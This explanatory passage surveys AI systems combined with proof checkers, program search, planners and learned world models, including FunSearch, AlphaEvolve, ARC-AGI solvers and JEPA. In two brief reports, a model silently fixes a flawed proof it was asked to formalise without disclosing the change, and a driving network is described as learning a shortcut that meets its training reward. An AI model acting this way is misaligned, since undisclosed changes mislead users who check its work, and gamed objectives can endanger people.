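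That statement and its companions in Alpöge's release take up only about twenty lines and build on definitions that experts have studied for years. Other theorems are much harder to state. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. Sometimes the code also proves less than the paper it comes with. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

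A formal proof also doesn't show that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted.

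Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and the mismatch doesn't affect the final theorem in Lean. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's stronger estimate has to check it separately.

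Outside mathematics, the hard part is usually stating the claim formally. Programmers can sometimes specify what a program should do and prove that it does so, but they can misstate the claim as easily as mathematicians can. If the specification of a sorting program says only that the output must be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. In the sciences, a proof can show what follows from a mathematical model but not whether the model is right. The Navier–Stokes theorem is about equations that treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, while real water consists of molecules. In law, nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable delay in delivering goods, so Lean can't check a language model's answer to a lawyer's question about one.

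## Language models combined with program search and planners

A proof assistant can only accept or reject a proof. For many other problems, a program can measure how good an answer is, for example by timing a piece of code or counting the vans that a delivery schedule needs. A search can then keep the best answers and ask a language model to improve them. Where there is no score, a program may still be able to test the model's answer against a few worked examples or a list of possible actions. Someone has to supply the score, the examples or the list, and sometimes supplies a good part of the solution too.

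### FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch searches for programs, using a language model to write them. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A point in n dimensions is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of points in which no three add up to zero in every position, where 3 and 6 count as zero. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would mean it was no longer a cap set, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3).

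Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496.

The researchers wrote two pieces of code themselves. One checks a cap set and counts its points, which gives the score. The other, which they call a skeleton, sorts all the points by priority and goes down the list, adding each point that doesn't complete a forbidden triple. It always produces a valid cap set, so only the order of the list is left to decide. The language model writes the short function that calculates each point's priority. The search starts from a function that gives every point a priority of zero, then repeats a loop:

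```
store the starting program and its score
repeat until the budget runs out:
    pick two good programs from the store
    show them to the language model, worse one first
    ask it for a better version
    run the new program and score the result
    if the program works, store it with its score
return the best program
```

The store consists of several separate populations, called islands. FunSearch periodically empties the worst half of the islands and refills them with copies of good programs from the others. This keeps one early success from taking over the search.

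FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. Its output was a program that people could read, which helped with a related problem. Mathematicians build large cap sets in high dimensions from smaller objects called admissible sets. The researchers read a program that FunSearch had written for an admissible set and noticed that it treated the positions symmetrically. They then searched only for symmetrical sets and found much larger ones.

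### What each part of FunSearch contributes

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports tests in which the researchers removed or replaced one part of the system at a time. The task was to find a particular kind of admissible set at its maximum size of 3,003 members.

| Version | Successful runs out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | 2 |
| One earlier program in each prompt, not two | 1 |
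| A single island | 0 |
| The same starting prompt every time | 0 |
| No human-written skeleton | 0 |
| A smaller open language model, StarCoder | 0 |
| Random edits, no language model | 0 |

With five runs each, the difference between two successes and none could easily be luck, so the sizes of the sets are better evidence. Judged by size, the skeleton and the use of earlier programs mattered most, while StarCoder came close enough to beat the previous record for a related quantity.

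The version without a language model made random changes, such as inserting an addition or swapping one variable for another. The researchers tuned these changes with FunSearch's best programs in mind, which should have given this version an advantage. Its runs still stalled at least 240 members short of the target after more than 50 million programs, whereas FunSearch needed about two million to reach it. The researchers also ran 1,024 copies of a conventional constraint solver for at least 50 hours each. Without handcrafted hints, the solver completed only the smallest of five admissible sets, while FunSearch completed four.

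The combination therefore did better than either the language model or the search alone. But it isn't reliable on the hardest problem, since only 4 of 140 runs reached 512 points.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

DeepMind's later system, AlphaEvolve, uses much the same loop on a larger scale. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file. It uses stronger language models, so it needs only thousands of attempts where FunSearch needed millions.

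Its best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by adding entries before multiplying, as in (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), and then combining the products. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Mathematicians knew some methods with fewer than 49, but these don't work on blocks, so they can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

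Every method that does work on blocks has the form

AB = L₁(A)R₁(B)P₁ + L₂(A)R₂(B)P₂ + … + Lᵣ(A)Rᵣ(B)Pᵣ

where each L adds up the entries of A with fixed weights, each R does the same for B, each P is a fixed matrix that puts the product in the right places, and r is the number of multiplications. For 4×4 matrices, each term has 16 weights in L, 16 in R and 16 in P. A method with 48 terms therefore has 2,304 weights, and all of them have to fit together exactly.

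AlphaEvolve's language models improved a program that searches for the weights, instead of guessing the weights themselves. The starting program used a standard method that begins with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the gap between the formula's answer and the true product. The models added random noise to keep the search from settling too early, and a penalty that pulls the weights towards whole and half numbers. The successful program came after 15 rounds of changes. To score each version, the evaluator ran it from many random starts, rounded the weights to exact values, and recorded the smallest r that worked and how often the program reached it.

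The method with 48 multiplications requires complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. In June 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication method that needs only ordinary fractions. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists 48 as the best known result and whether 47 is possible as an unsolved problem. The saving of one multiplication in 49 grows when the method is applied repeatedly. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the method applies six times over and needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

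AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 other mathematical problems, matching the best known answer on about 75% of them and improving it on about 20%. Some of the improvements are tiny. In a problem of Paul Erdős's about how much two sets of numbers must overlap, it lowered the best upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The value of its practical results is easier to judge. It found a seven-line rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres, and a faster program for multiplying matrices that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

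People chose what AlphaEvolve should look for. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to state them. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* leaves it to the customer to supply the evaluator. Because the evaluator must run automatically, AlphaEvolve can't work on problems that need laboratory experiments unless someone has a good simulation.

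### Is it the evolution?

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed and found that each part helped. In the version without evolution, the language model always saw the same starting program, so the test shows that building on earlier attempts helps, but not that the elaborate store of programs is a good way to do it. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 broadly similar systems in recommendation and ranking, whose developers had not compared any of them with a random search on the same budget.

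In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made that comparison on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 per problem on each of three methods. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The second asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best. The third showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of quality. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and random selection did so on six.

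The simple methods didn't always come close to AlphaEvolve. One problem is to find how many equal balls can touch a central ball in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record, while none of the three simple methods got past 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so we can't tell from the gap how much its evolutionary method contributed.

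Reformulating the problem helped more than changing the search method. On a problem about a function and its Fourier transform, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482, a gain almost 20 times as large. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) also began by reformulating their problem, which let them solve larger cases than anyone had before. Expert advice helped too. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of circles into a square in all three runs when its prompt included advice on how to pack them, but in only one of three runs without it.

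In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave each method 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost about $4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 40 problems came from programming contests where no exact solution is known and better programs score more points.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Write every program from scratch, keep the best | 96 | 1,426 |
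| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1,402 |
| Revise one program throughout | 36 | 1,458 |
| Revise a program six times, then start afresh | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve, the researchers' own design | 41 | 1,542 |

Stored programs filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, so each new program used up more of the token budget. Token use doesn't fully explain the lower score, because ShinkaEvolve still trailed FlashEvolve by 108 points when it had twice as many tokens. FlashEvolve, which builds on the best program so far and restarts when it gets stuck, did no better than starting afresh every six revisions.

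Revision clearly helped in this test, but a large store of programs didn't. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) also supports revision, despite seeming to contradict this result. Evolution beat plain prompting at writing programs that control mobile networks, but the prompting never used the results of earlier attempts. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports breaking ten records for $28 with a single script and no database of programs.

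These budgets are small, and larger ones could change the ranking. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three evolutionary methods across many budgets in *Evolution or Illusion?*. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single starting point was the best with 40. A store of varied programs could therefore be more useful in long searches like FunSearch's.

### When the score is noisy

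A search tends to select programs with high scores, including those that were only lucky. Suppose 100 programs each answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run, and a search tests each one on 90 questions. By chance alone, the best score will be about 73%, and the search will select that program as a large improvement even though it is no better than the others.

Gideoni and colleagues found this effect when they used search to design scaffolds, which are series of calls to a language model that together solve a mathematics problem. The best designs scored well during the search but much worse on new questions. All of them did worse than majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. FunSearch didn't face this problem with cap sets because counting the points in a cap set involves no chance.

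### Training the model during the search

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the language model's parameters never change, so it can learn from earlier attempts only when they are in its prompt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a successor, TTT-Discover, that trains the model by reinforcement learning on the one problem it is trying to solve, so the model gradually specialises in that problem.

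Reinforcement learning usually trains a model to do well on average, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. A model that scores 40 nine times and 95 once is more useful for discovery than one that scores 60 every time. It also doesn't matter if the model becomes worse at everything else, since its developers need it for only one problem.

TTT-Discover lowered the bound in Erdős's overlap problem to 0.380876. The change is small, but it is 24 times the improvement AlphaEvolve had made. TTT-Discover also wrote programs for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. The researchers chose problems with a continuous score, which avoids the difficulty of learning from rare successes.

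### Inferring a rule from a few grids

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Here is a very easy puzzle of this kind, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty square:

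```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
5 0 0     0 0 5      0 7 0     0 7 0      4 4 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      7 0 0  →  0 0 7      0 0 6  →  ? ? ?
```

Example 1 fits at least two rules: reflect the grid from left to right, or move everything two squares to the right. Moving everything would push the upper 7 in Example 2 off the grid, so the rule must be reflection. The answer is 0 4 4 in the top row and 6 0 0 in the bottom row.

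Every puzzle has a different rule, so a programmer can't write the rules down in advance, and a handful of examples is far too few to train an ordinary neural network. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, usually combines two or more rules in a puzzle and leaves out puzzles that a program can solve by trying every possibility. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize reported in the launch announcement (quoted in Willison, 2025) that language models without written-out reasoning then scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits, while at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts.

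A symbolic solver starts with a list of operations, such as reflecting, recolouring or moving a shape, and searches for a combination that reproduces all the examples. With 50 operations, there are about 6 million four-step programs and about 16 billion six-step programs, so the solver needs some way to estimate which ones are worth trying.

### AlexNot

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a purely symbolic solver that Case and Danger built to find out how far a system could get without any neural network. It evolves a population of programs, much as FunSearch does, but the proposed changes come from hand-written pattern-matchers instead of a language model.

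AlexNot selects programs that compress the examples, or describe them briefly. A program that stored the two output grids above would reproduce both examples, but it would be longer than the instruction "reflect" and couldn't produce an output for the test grid. A common way to balance brevity against accuracy is to add the length of the program to the length of the corrections it needs, and choose the program with the smallest total. AlexNot keeps a range of good programs instead of only the best one, because several rules may fit the examples.

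| System | Method | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic search | 13.33% |
| NVARC | Neural network | 24.03% |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | Combination | 31.53% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Large language model | 95.8% |

NVARC won the 2025 ARC Prize contest. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it trained heavily on artificial puzzles and built on a system that trains on each puzzle at test time.

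The scores in the table don't all come from the same puzzles. AlexNot's 13.33% is from the public set, which its developers could study, while NVARC's 24.03% is from the private set that decided the contest. The 31.53% comes from the contest leaderboard, so its 7.5-point lead over NVARC's score doesn't exactly measure what AlexNot added, but it suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC misses.

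AlexNot's cost is more impressive than its score. It runs in 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs $0.000035 per puzzle, so all 240 hidden contest puzzles cost less than one cent. Case and Danger estimate that this is over 5,000 times cheaper than the top contest entries of 2025, which would make those entries cost about 20 cents per puzzle.

In early 2025 someone could argue that language models needed a symbolic partner to solve such puzzles at all. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%, a result the ARC Prize published in November 2026, so that argument is no longer tenable, at least for a language model with heavy training in written-out reasoning. OpenAI doesn't disclose that training in detail, so outsiders can't tell how many similar puzzles it included. The remaining arguments for AlexNot's approach are that it is cheap and that people can read its reasoning. Case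 and Danger themselves don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

Much of AlexNot's knowledge came from its developers, who wrote its operations and pattern-matchers. They didn't write rules for particular puzzles, but they decided that shapes, symmetry and counting were worth looking for. A language model has to learn these ideas in training, which takes far more computation but also works for problems other than grids.

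### Language models that test their own rules

A language model can also supply the guesses in a search. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a system that uses Grok-4 to write 30 possible rules in English for each puzzle. If none of them reproduces all the examples, the system prompts the model to revise the best five one by one. If that fails too, it prompts the model with the best five together to write five new rules, so it tries at most 40 rules per puzzle.

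The company Poetiq built a similar loop in which GPT-5.2 writes code. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how the system runs the code, checks it, repairs errors and combines several independent runs. A computer runs code more reliably than a model applies a rule written in English. However, a rule such as "complete the damaged pattern" is easy to write in English but hard to program.

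In both loops, the puzzle author's examples act as the checker. They are a weaker check than a proof assistant. Someone who saw only Example 1 above could write a program that moves everything to the right, and it would pass.

### Planners and LLM-Modulo

A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and works out a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The list gives the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. Planners are an old part of symbolic AI and can be very reliable, but someone has to write the list.

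Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that language models can't plan reliably but are good at suggesting plans. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes pairing a language model with a sound checker, which never approves an invalid plan. The model proposes a complete plan, the checker looks for errors, and the model tries again with a list of those errors.

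Suppose block A is on block B, block C is on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. The model proposes picking up B and putting it on C. The checker reports that the first step is impossible because A is on top of B. The model then proposes moving A to the table first, and the checker accepts the new plan. If the model never finds a valid plan, the loop ends without an answer, which is usually better than a wrong answer.

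GPT-4 solved about a third of such block problems on its own. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, it solved 82% of them and 70% of problems about transporting packages, but only 10% of a disguised version of the block problems. The disguise replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words but keeps the structure the same, so both versions are equally easy for a planner. The checker could reject GPT-4's bad plans for the disguised problems, but GPT-4 still rarely proposed correct ones.

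Detailed error messages from a checker may matter less than they seem to. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati found that asking the model again, without detailed feedback, until a sound checker accepted its answer kept most of the benefit. The model performed much worse when it checked its own answers.

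Newer models need the checker less on problems of this size. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones without outside help. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-established planner. GPT-5 did worse on problems with disguised names, but its performance dropped less than that of earlier models.

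These results undermine the claim that language models can't plan, but a checker is still useful. A model that is right 97.8% of the time gives about one wrong plan in 45, and without a checker nobody knows which one it is. For problems already written formally, an ordinary planner also needs much less computation. The language model is more useful when a person describes the task in everyday words, because it can help translate the description into a formal one. As with proof assistants, the checker can't detect mistakes in that translation.

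### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

A robot also has to see its surroundings and move its arm. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University compared such models with a hybrid in which neural networks recognise patterns and a symbolic planner chooses the moves. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle used in Apple's study of reasoning models, with blocks instead of disks.

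Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reports the results:

| | Three blocks | Four blocks, not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with planner | 95% | 78% |
| Best vision-language-action model | 34% | 0% |

The hybrid also used nearly 100 times less energy.

The four-block puzzle is both new and longer, taking at least 15 moves instead of 7. If every move were equally likely to succeed, a system that solved three blocks 95% of the time would solve four 90% of the time, and one that solved three 34% of the time would solve four about 10% of the time. The neural model's failure on four blocks is therefore not much worse than expected from its weak result on three. The hybrid solved four blocks 78% of the time, below the expected 90%, so the larger puzzle was also harder for it than the extra length alone would explain. The planner's clearest advantage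 is on the three-block puzzle, which both systems had trained for.

Marcus points out that the Tufts system is purpose-built and that a general one would have to work out for itself what each task requires. The Tower of Hanoi is ideal for a planner because its rules fit in a sentence and never change. In a kitchen, someone would have to describe what happens when a robot tilts a full pan or pulls a plate from the bottom of a pile, and no one has a complete list of such effects.

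A hybrid can also fail when its neural network gives the planner wrong information. The planner reasons about symbolic statements such as "the red block is on the left peg", and the network decides from a picture whether they are true. If the network is wrong, the planner can produce a valid plan for a situation that doesn't exist. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe a less obvious version of this problem. A driving system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its training rewards only correct stopping, the network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, since the car stops either way. The mistake has no effect until someone uses the same network in an ambulance, which is allowed to drive through red lights and so might not stop for pedestrians.

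## World models learned from video and action

A world model learns the effects of actions from data, whereas the planners in the previous section need someone to write them down. Yann LeCun defines a world model as a system that predicts the state that will follow from the current state of the world and an imagined action (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A robot with a good world model could compare the likely results of several actions before moving.

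LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, wants world models to replace language models, not just supplement them. In *World Models* (2026), he advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. He asks why AI can pass the bar exam and win mathematics olympiads but can't clear a dinner table, which any ten-year-old can do without training.

### LeCun's arithmetic

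LeCun's best-known argument compares amounts of data. According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he puts the training text of a large language model at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, with about three bytes each. At the upper figure, that makes

30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

which he rounds to 100. A person who read for nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second. The child's eyes have therefore supplied

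16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

LeCun concludes that text alone will never lead to human-level AI, because people learn most of what they know by watching the world and acting in it.

The comparison depends heavily on the figures used. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun estimated that the eyes take in 20 megabytes a second and that the training text totals 20 terabytes, which gave the child more than 50 times as much data as the model. With his current figures, the ratio is about 1.3 to 1. If a leading model trains on 200 trillion tokens, which is within Dwarkesh Patel's estimate, it has taken in five times as many bytes as the child.

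Bytes also measure storage rather than useful information. A video of 16,000 hours of falling snow could take up as much space as four years of a child's visual input. Fridman objected in the interview that language is already compressed. For example, "glass breaks when dropped" takes 25 bytes, and a child might need to see several accidents to learn the same thing. Text can be compressed further. A model with Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 could in principle store each token in 2.8 bits (1.94/ln 2), which would shrink the 90 terabytes to about 10. The signal from the eyes would shrink too, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next, but LeCun doesn't estimate by how much.

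Patel's point about people born blind applies here too. They get none of the 115 terabytes, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters most. But their example doesn't refute LeCun's more general claim that intelligence needs contact with some reality, even a simulated one.

V-JEPA 2, a model LeCun's team built at Meta, trained on a million hours of video, over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. Yet LeCun says robots are still nowhere near as capable as a house cat. More video is evidently not enough without a better way of learning from it, which LeCun believes he has found.

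### Why predicting pixels is hard

A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but no network can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun gives the example of a camera turning to show more of a room. A viewer can guess that there will be a wall and perhaps a lamp, but can't predict the texture of the carpet from what the camera has shown so far.

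A network that must predict a single value for each pixel minimises its expected squared error by predicting the average of the possible values. Suppose a white ball on a black table is equally likely to roll left or right. The spot on the left will then be white (1) or black (0) with equal probability, so the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.5. The same is true of the spot on the right. A network trained on squared error therefore predicts a grey smudge in both places, even though the ball can only end up in one of them.

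### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. It predicts a list of numbers that describes the next image, and this description can leave out details such as the carpet.

An encoder first turns the current image x into such a list, Enc(x). A predictor takes this list and an action a and estimates the encoding of the next image. The encoder then processes the image y that actually came next, and training reduces the difference between the two encodings. A typical loss is

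loss = ‖Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y)‖² + λR

where the first term adds up the squared differences between the predicted and actual numbers, and λ sets the weight of a second term, R.

Suppose the encoding is a single number that happens to track the position of a robot's hand. The current image is encoded as 2, the action is "one step to the right", and the predictor outputs 3. If the next image is encoded as 3.2, the squared error is 0.04. But if the encoder gave 0 for every image, the predictor could reach zero error by always outputting 0. Researchers call this collapse, and R is there to prevent it.

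One version of R, called SIGReg, penalises a batch of encodings if they don't spread out in a bell curve in every direction. A program picks random directions, measures how far along each one the encodings lie, and tests whether the measurements fit the curve. Identical encodings fail this test. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, trained an earlier model called LeWorldModel (LeWM) with and without this penalty on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. They then used a simple formula to recover the block's state from the encodings. The R², where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.95 with the penalty and 0.00 without it. V-JEPA instead avoids collapse by comparing its predictions with encodings from a second copy of the encoder that changes more slowly.

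To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted result is close to that encoding. If the goal's encoding is 5, three steps to the right might give a prediction of 4.9, a squared distance of 0.01, and three steps to the left a prediction of −1, a squared distance of 36. The robot chooses the first plan, carries out part of it, looks again and makes a new plan. According to LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, engineers have long used this method, called model-predictive control, but the learned model is new. A designer can also add a penalty for dangerous predicted states, which LeCun calls a guardrail.

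Leaving out unpredictable details is risky because some of them may matter. A robot that has to catch the rolling ball needs to know which way it might go. LeCun's full design therefore includes an extra variable that represents the different possible outcomes. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which JEPAs made the opposite mistake, favouring irrelevant parts of a scene because they persisted from one moment to the next and were therefore easy to predict.

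### Models that generate the pixels

Other world models produce images. Google DeepMind's Genie models let a user move through a scene, generating each frame in response to the user's controls. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that generates up to a minute of high-resolution video while the user controls the camera, and can build a 3D scene from a few photographs. World Labs reports that the model improves with more training compute.

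LeCun states in his 2025 slides that generative architectures do not work for images and video. Atlas is good evidence against this if "work" means producing sharp, consistent pictures. Atlas uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one possible picture, so it doesn't have to average the possibilities. A diffusion model can show the ball on the table on the left in one video and on the right in the next.

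LeCun's more defensible claim is that a robot doesn't need such pictures. To decide where to put a cup, it has to predict whether the cup will fall, and computing the reflections on the cup is wasted effort. It is less clear whether learning to generate the reflections teaches a network something useful. Fu and colleagues describe Fast-WAM, a robot model that learns to generate video during training but doesn't generate it when controlling the robot. This design makes sense only if learning to generate video is useful in itself.

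The Dreamer systems, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, combine elements of both approaches. Like a JEPA, Dreamer predicts compact encodings, and it learns to act from the sequences it predicts. But during training it also reconstructs the image from each encoding, which keeps the encodings from collapsing and forces them to include visual detail, whether or not the task needs it.

### From video to robots

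V-JEPA 2 learned in two stages. In the first, researchers hid parts of ordinary videos and trained the network to predict the encodings of the hidden parts. These videos don't record muscle or motor activity, so the network couldn't learn the effects of its own actions. In the second stage, Mahmoud Assran and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The combined system, V-JEPA 2-AC, could then control robot arms in two laboratories that hadn't supplied any of the training data. Meta reported that it succeeded in picking up and placing unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time. This is the best support here for LeCun's view that watching can replace much of the practice a robot would otherwise need, though picking up a cup is much simpler than clearing a table.

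LeWAM, from October 2026, learns everything in one stage. It has about 17 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it trains on recordings of robots without rewards. Besides its encoder and predictor, it has a part that learns which actions usually came next in the recordings. To plan, LeWAM draws several action sequences from this part, whereas the earlier model, LeWM, starts from random actions. LeWAM then predicts where each sequence would lead, adjusts the actions to bring the result closer to the goal, and chooses the best sequence.

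Fu and colleagues compared the two in simulation:

| | LeWM | LeWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten tasks | 50.9% | 93.5% |
| Tasks with a lot of contact between objects | 28.6% | 89.7% |
| Four tasks with the goal 100 steps away | 10.9% | 46.2% |
| Plans per second | 1.62 | 52.5 |

The gains are large, but a better model of the world probably explains only a small part of them. LeWAM succeeded 86.7% of the time on average across four tasks when it carried out the actions it had learned to imitate, without planning, so planning could add at most 13.3 percentage points on average. On the block-pushing task, planning added 14.7 points.

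The results on real robots were much weaker. Each system had 30 attempts at each of three tasks:

| | Pick and place | Push a block | Stack rolls of tape | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, which imitates demonstrations | 19 | 16 | 0 | 38.9% |
| LeWAM with a fixed V-JEPA 2.1 encoder | 15 | 12 | 5 | 35.6% |
| LeWAM | 16 | 8 | 6 | 33.3% |
| π0.5, a vision-language-action model | 14 | 3 | 9 | 28.9% |

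With 90 attempts per system, most of these differences could easily be luck. LeWAM needed about a thirteenth as much computation as π0.5 and no more than Diffusion Policy, which has no world model. In these trials, LeWAM imitated demonstrations rather than planning with its world model, so the results provide no evidence about whether planning with a learned model works outside simulation.

A second model from October has the same name and a similar design. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes planning with this model as slow and leaves tests on real-world data to future work. Real scenes are harder partly because they contain many things that don't affect the task.

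LeCun expects longer tasks to require planning at several levels, with the higher levels predicting further ahead in less detail. For example, a person traveling from New York University to Paris first plans to get to the airport and catch a plane, then works out how to find a taxi, and finally decides which muscles to move. LeWAM plans at only one level, and Fu and colleagues list a higher-level planner as future work.

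### Do models of text and images converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), Balestriero and LeCun try to show when this convergence must happen and argue that predicting the next token is an inefficient way to produce it.

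They trained a text model with 109 million parameters to give similar encodings to different descriptions of the same image, without ever seeing the image. They then compared it with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, on 1,024 images and their captions. For each pair, a program finds the ten images that DINOv2 places closest to the image and the ten captions that the text model places closest to the caption, then counts how many of the neighbours correspond. The score is the average share that match:

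| Text model | Score | Matching neighbours out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 109M JEPA | 0.184 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a language model | 0.154 | 1.54 |
| 109M model, same texts, next-token prediction | 0.111 | 1.11 |
| Chance | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The score measures whether two models represent the same things as similar. A model can get a high score by placing captions about dogs on beaches near each other, without being able to answer a question about a dog or a beach. The JEPA only turns text into a list of numbers, so it can't do a sum or write a plan, and its higher score doesn't mean it reasons better than Qwen. The score is also an imperfect measure of how much a model has learned from images. CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, scores only 0.124, probably because it learned to match CLIP's own image encoder instead of DINOv2.

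The lead over Qwen also depends on images, because another AI system that could see them wrote most of the descriptions. When paraphrases written from text alone replaced these descriptions, the JEPA's score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The score also varied between training runs. One of four, with a different setting, scored only 0.121, though the average of all four was still above Qwen. The fairer comparison is with next-token prediction on the same texts, where the JEPA reached about the same score with 42 times fewer training samples, but its training also used extra information about which texts belong together.

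### How much the theorem proves

Balestriero and LeCun prove that JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data, such as photographs and captions, can learn the same encoding, apart from a rotation. This happens if their training pairs connect the same states of the world and the best solution is unique apart from rotation. A rotation doesn't change the distances between encodings, so each item keeps the same neighbours.

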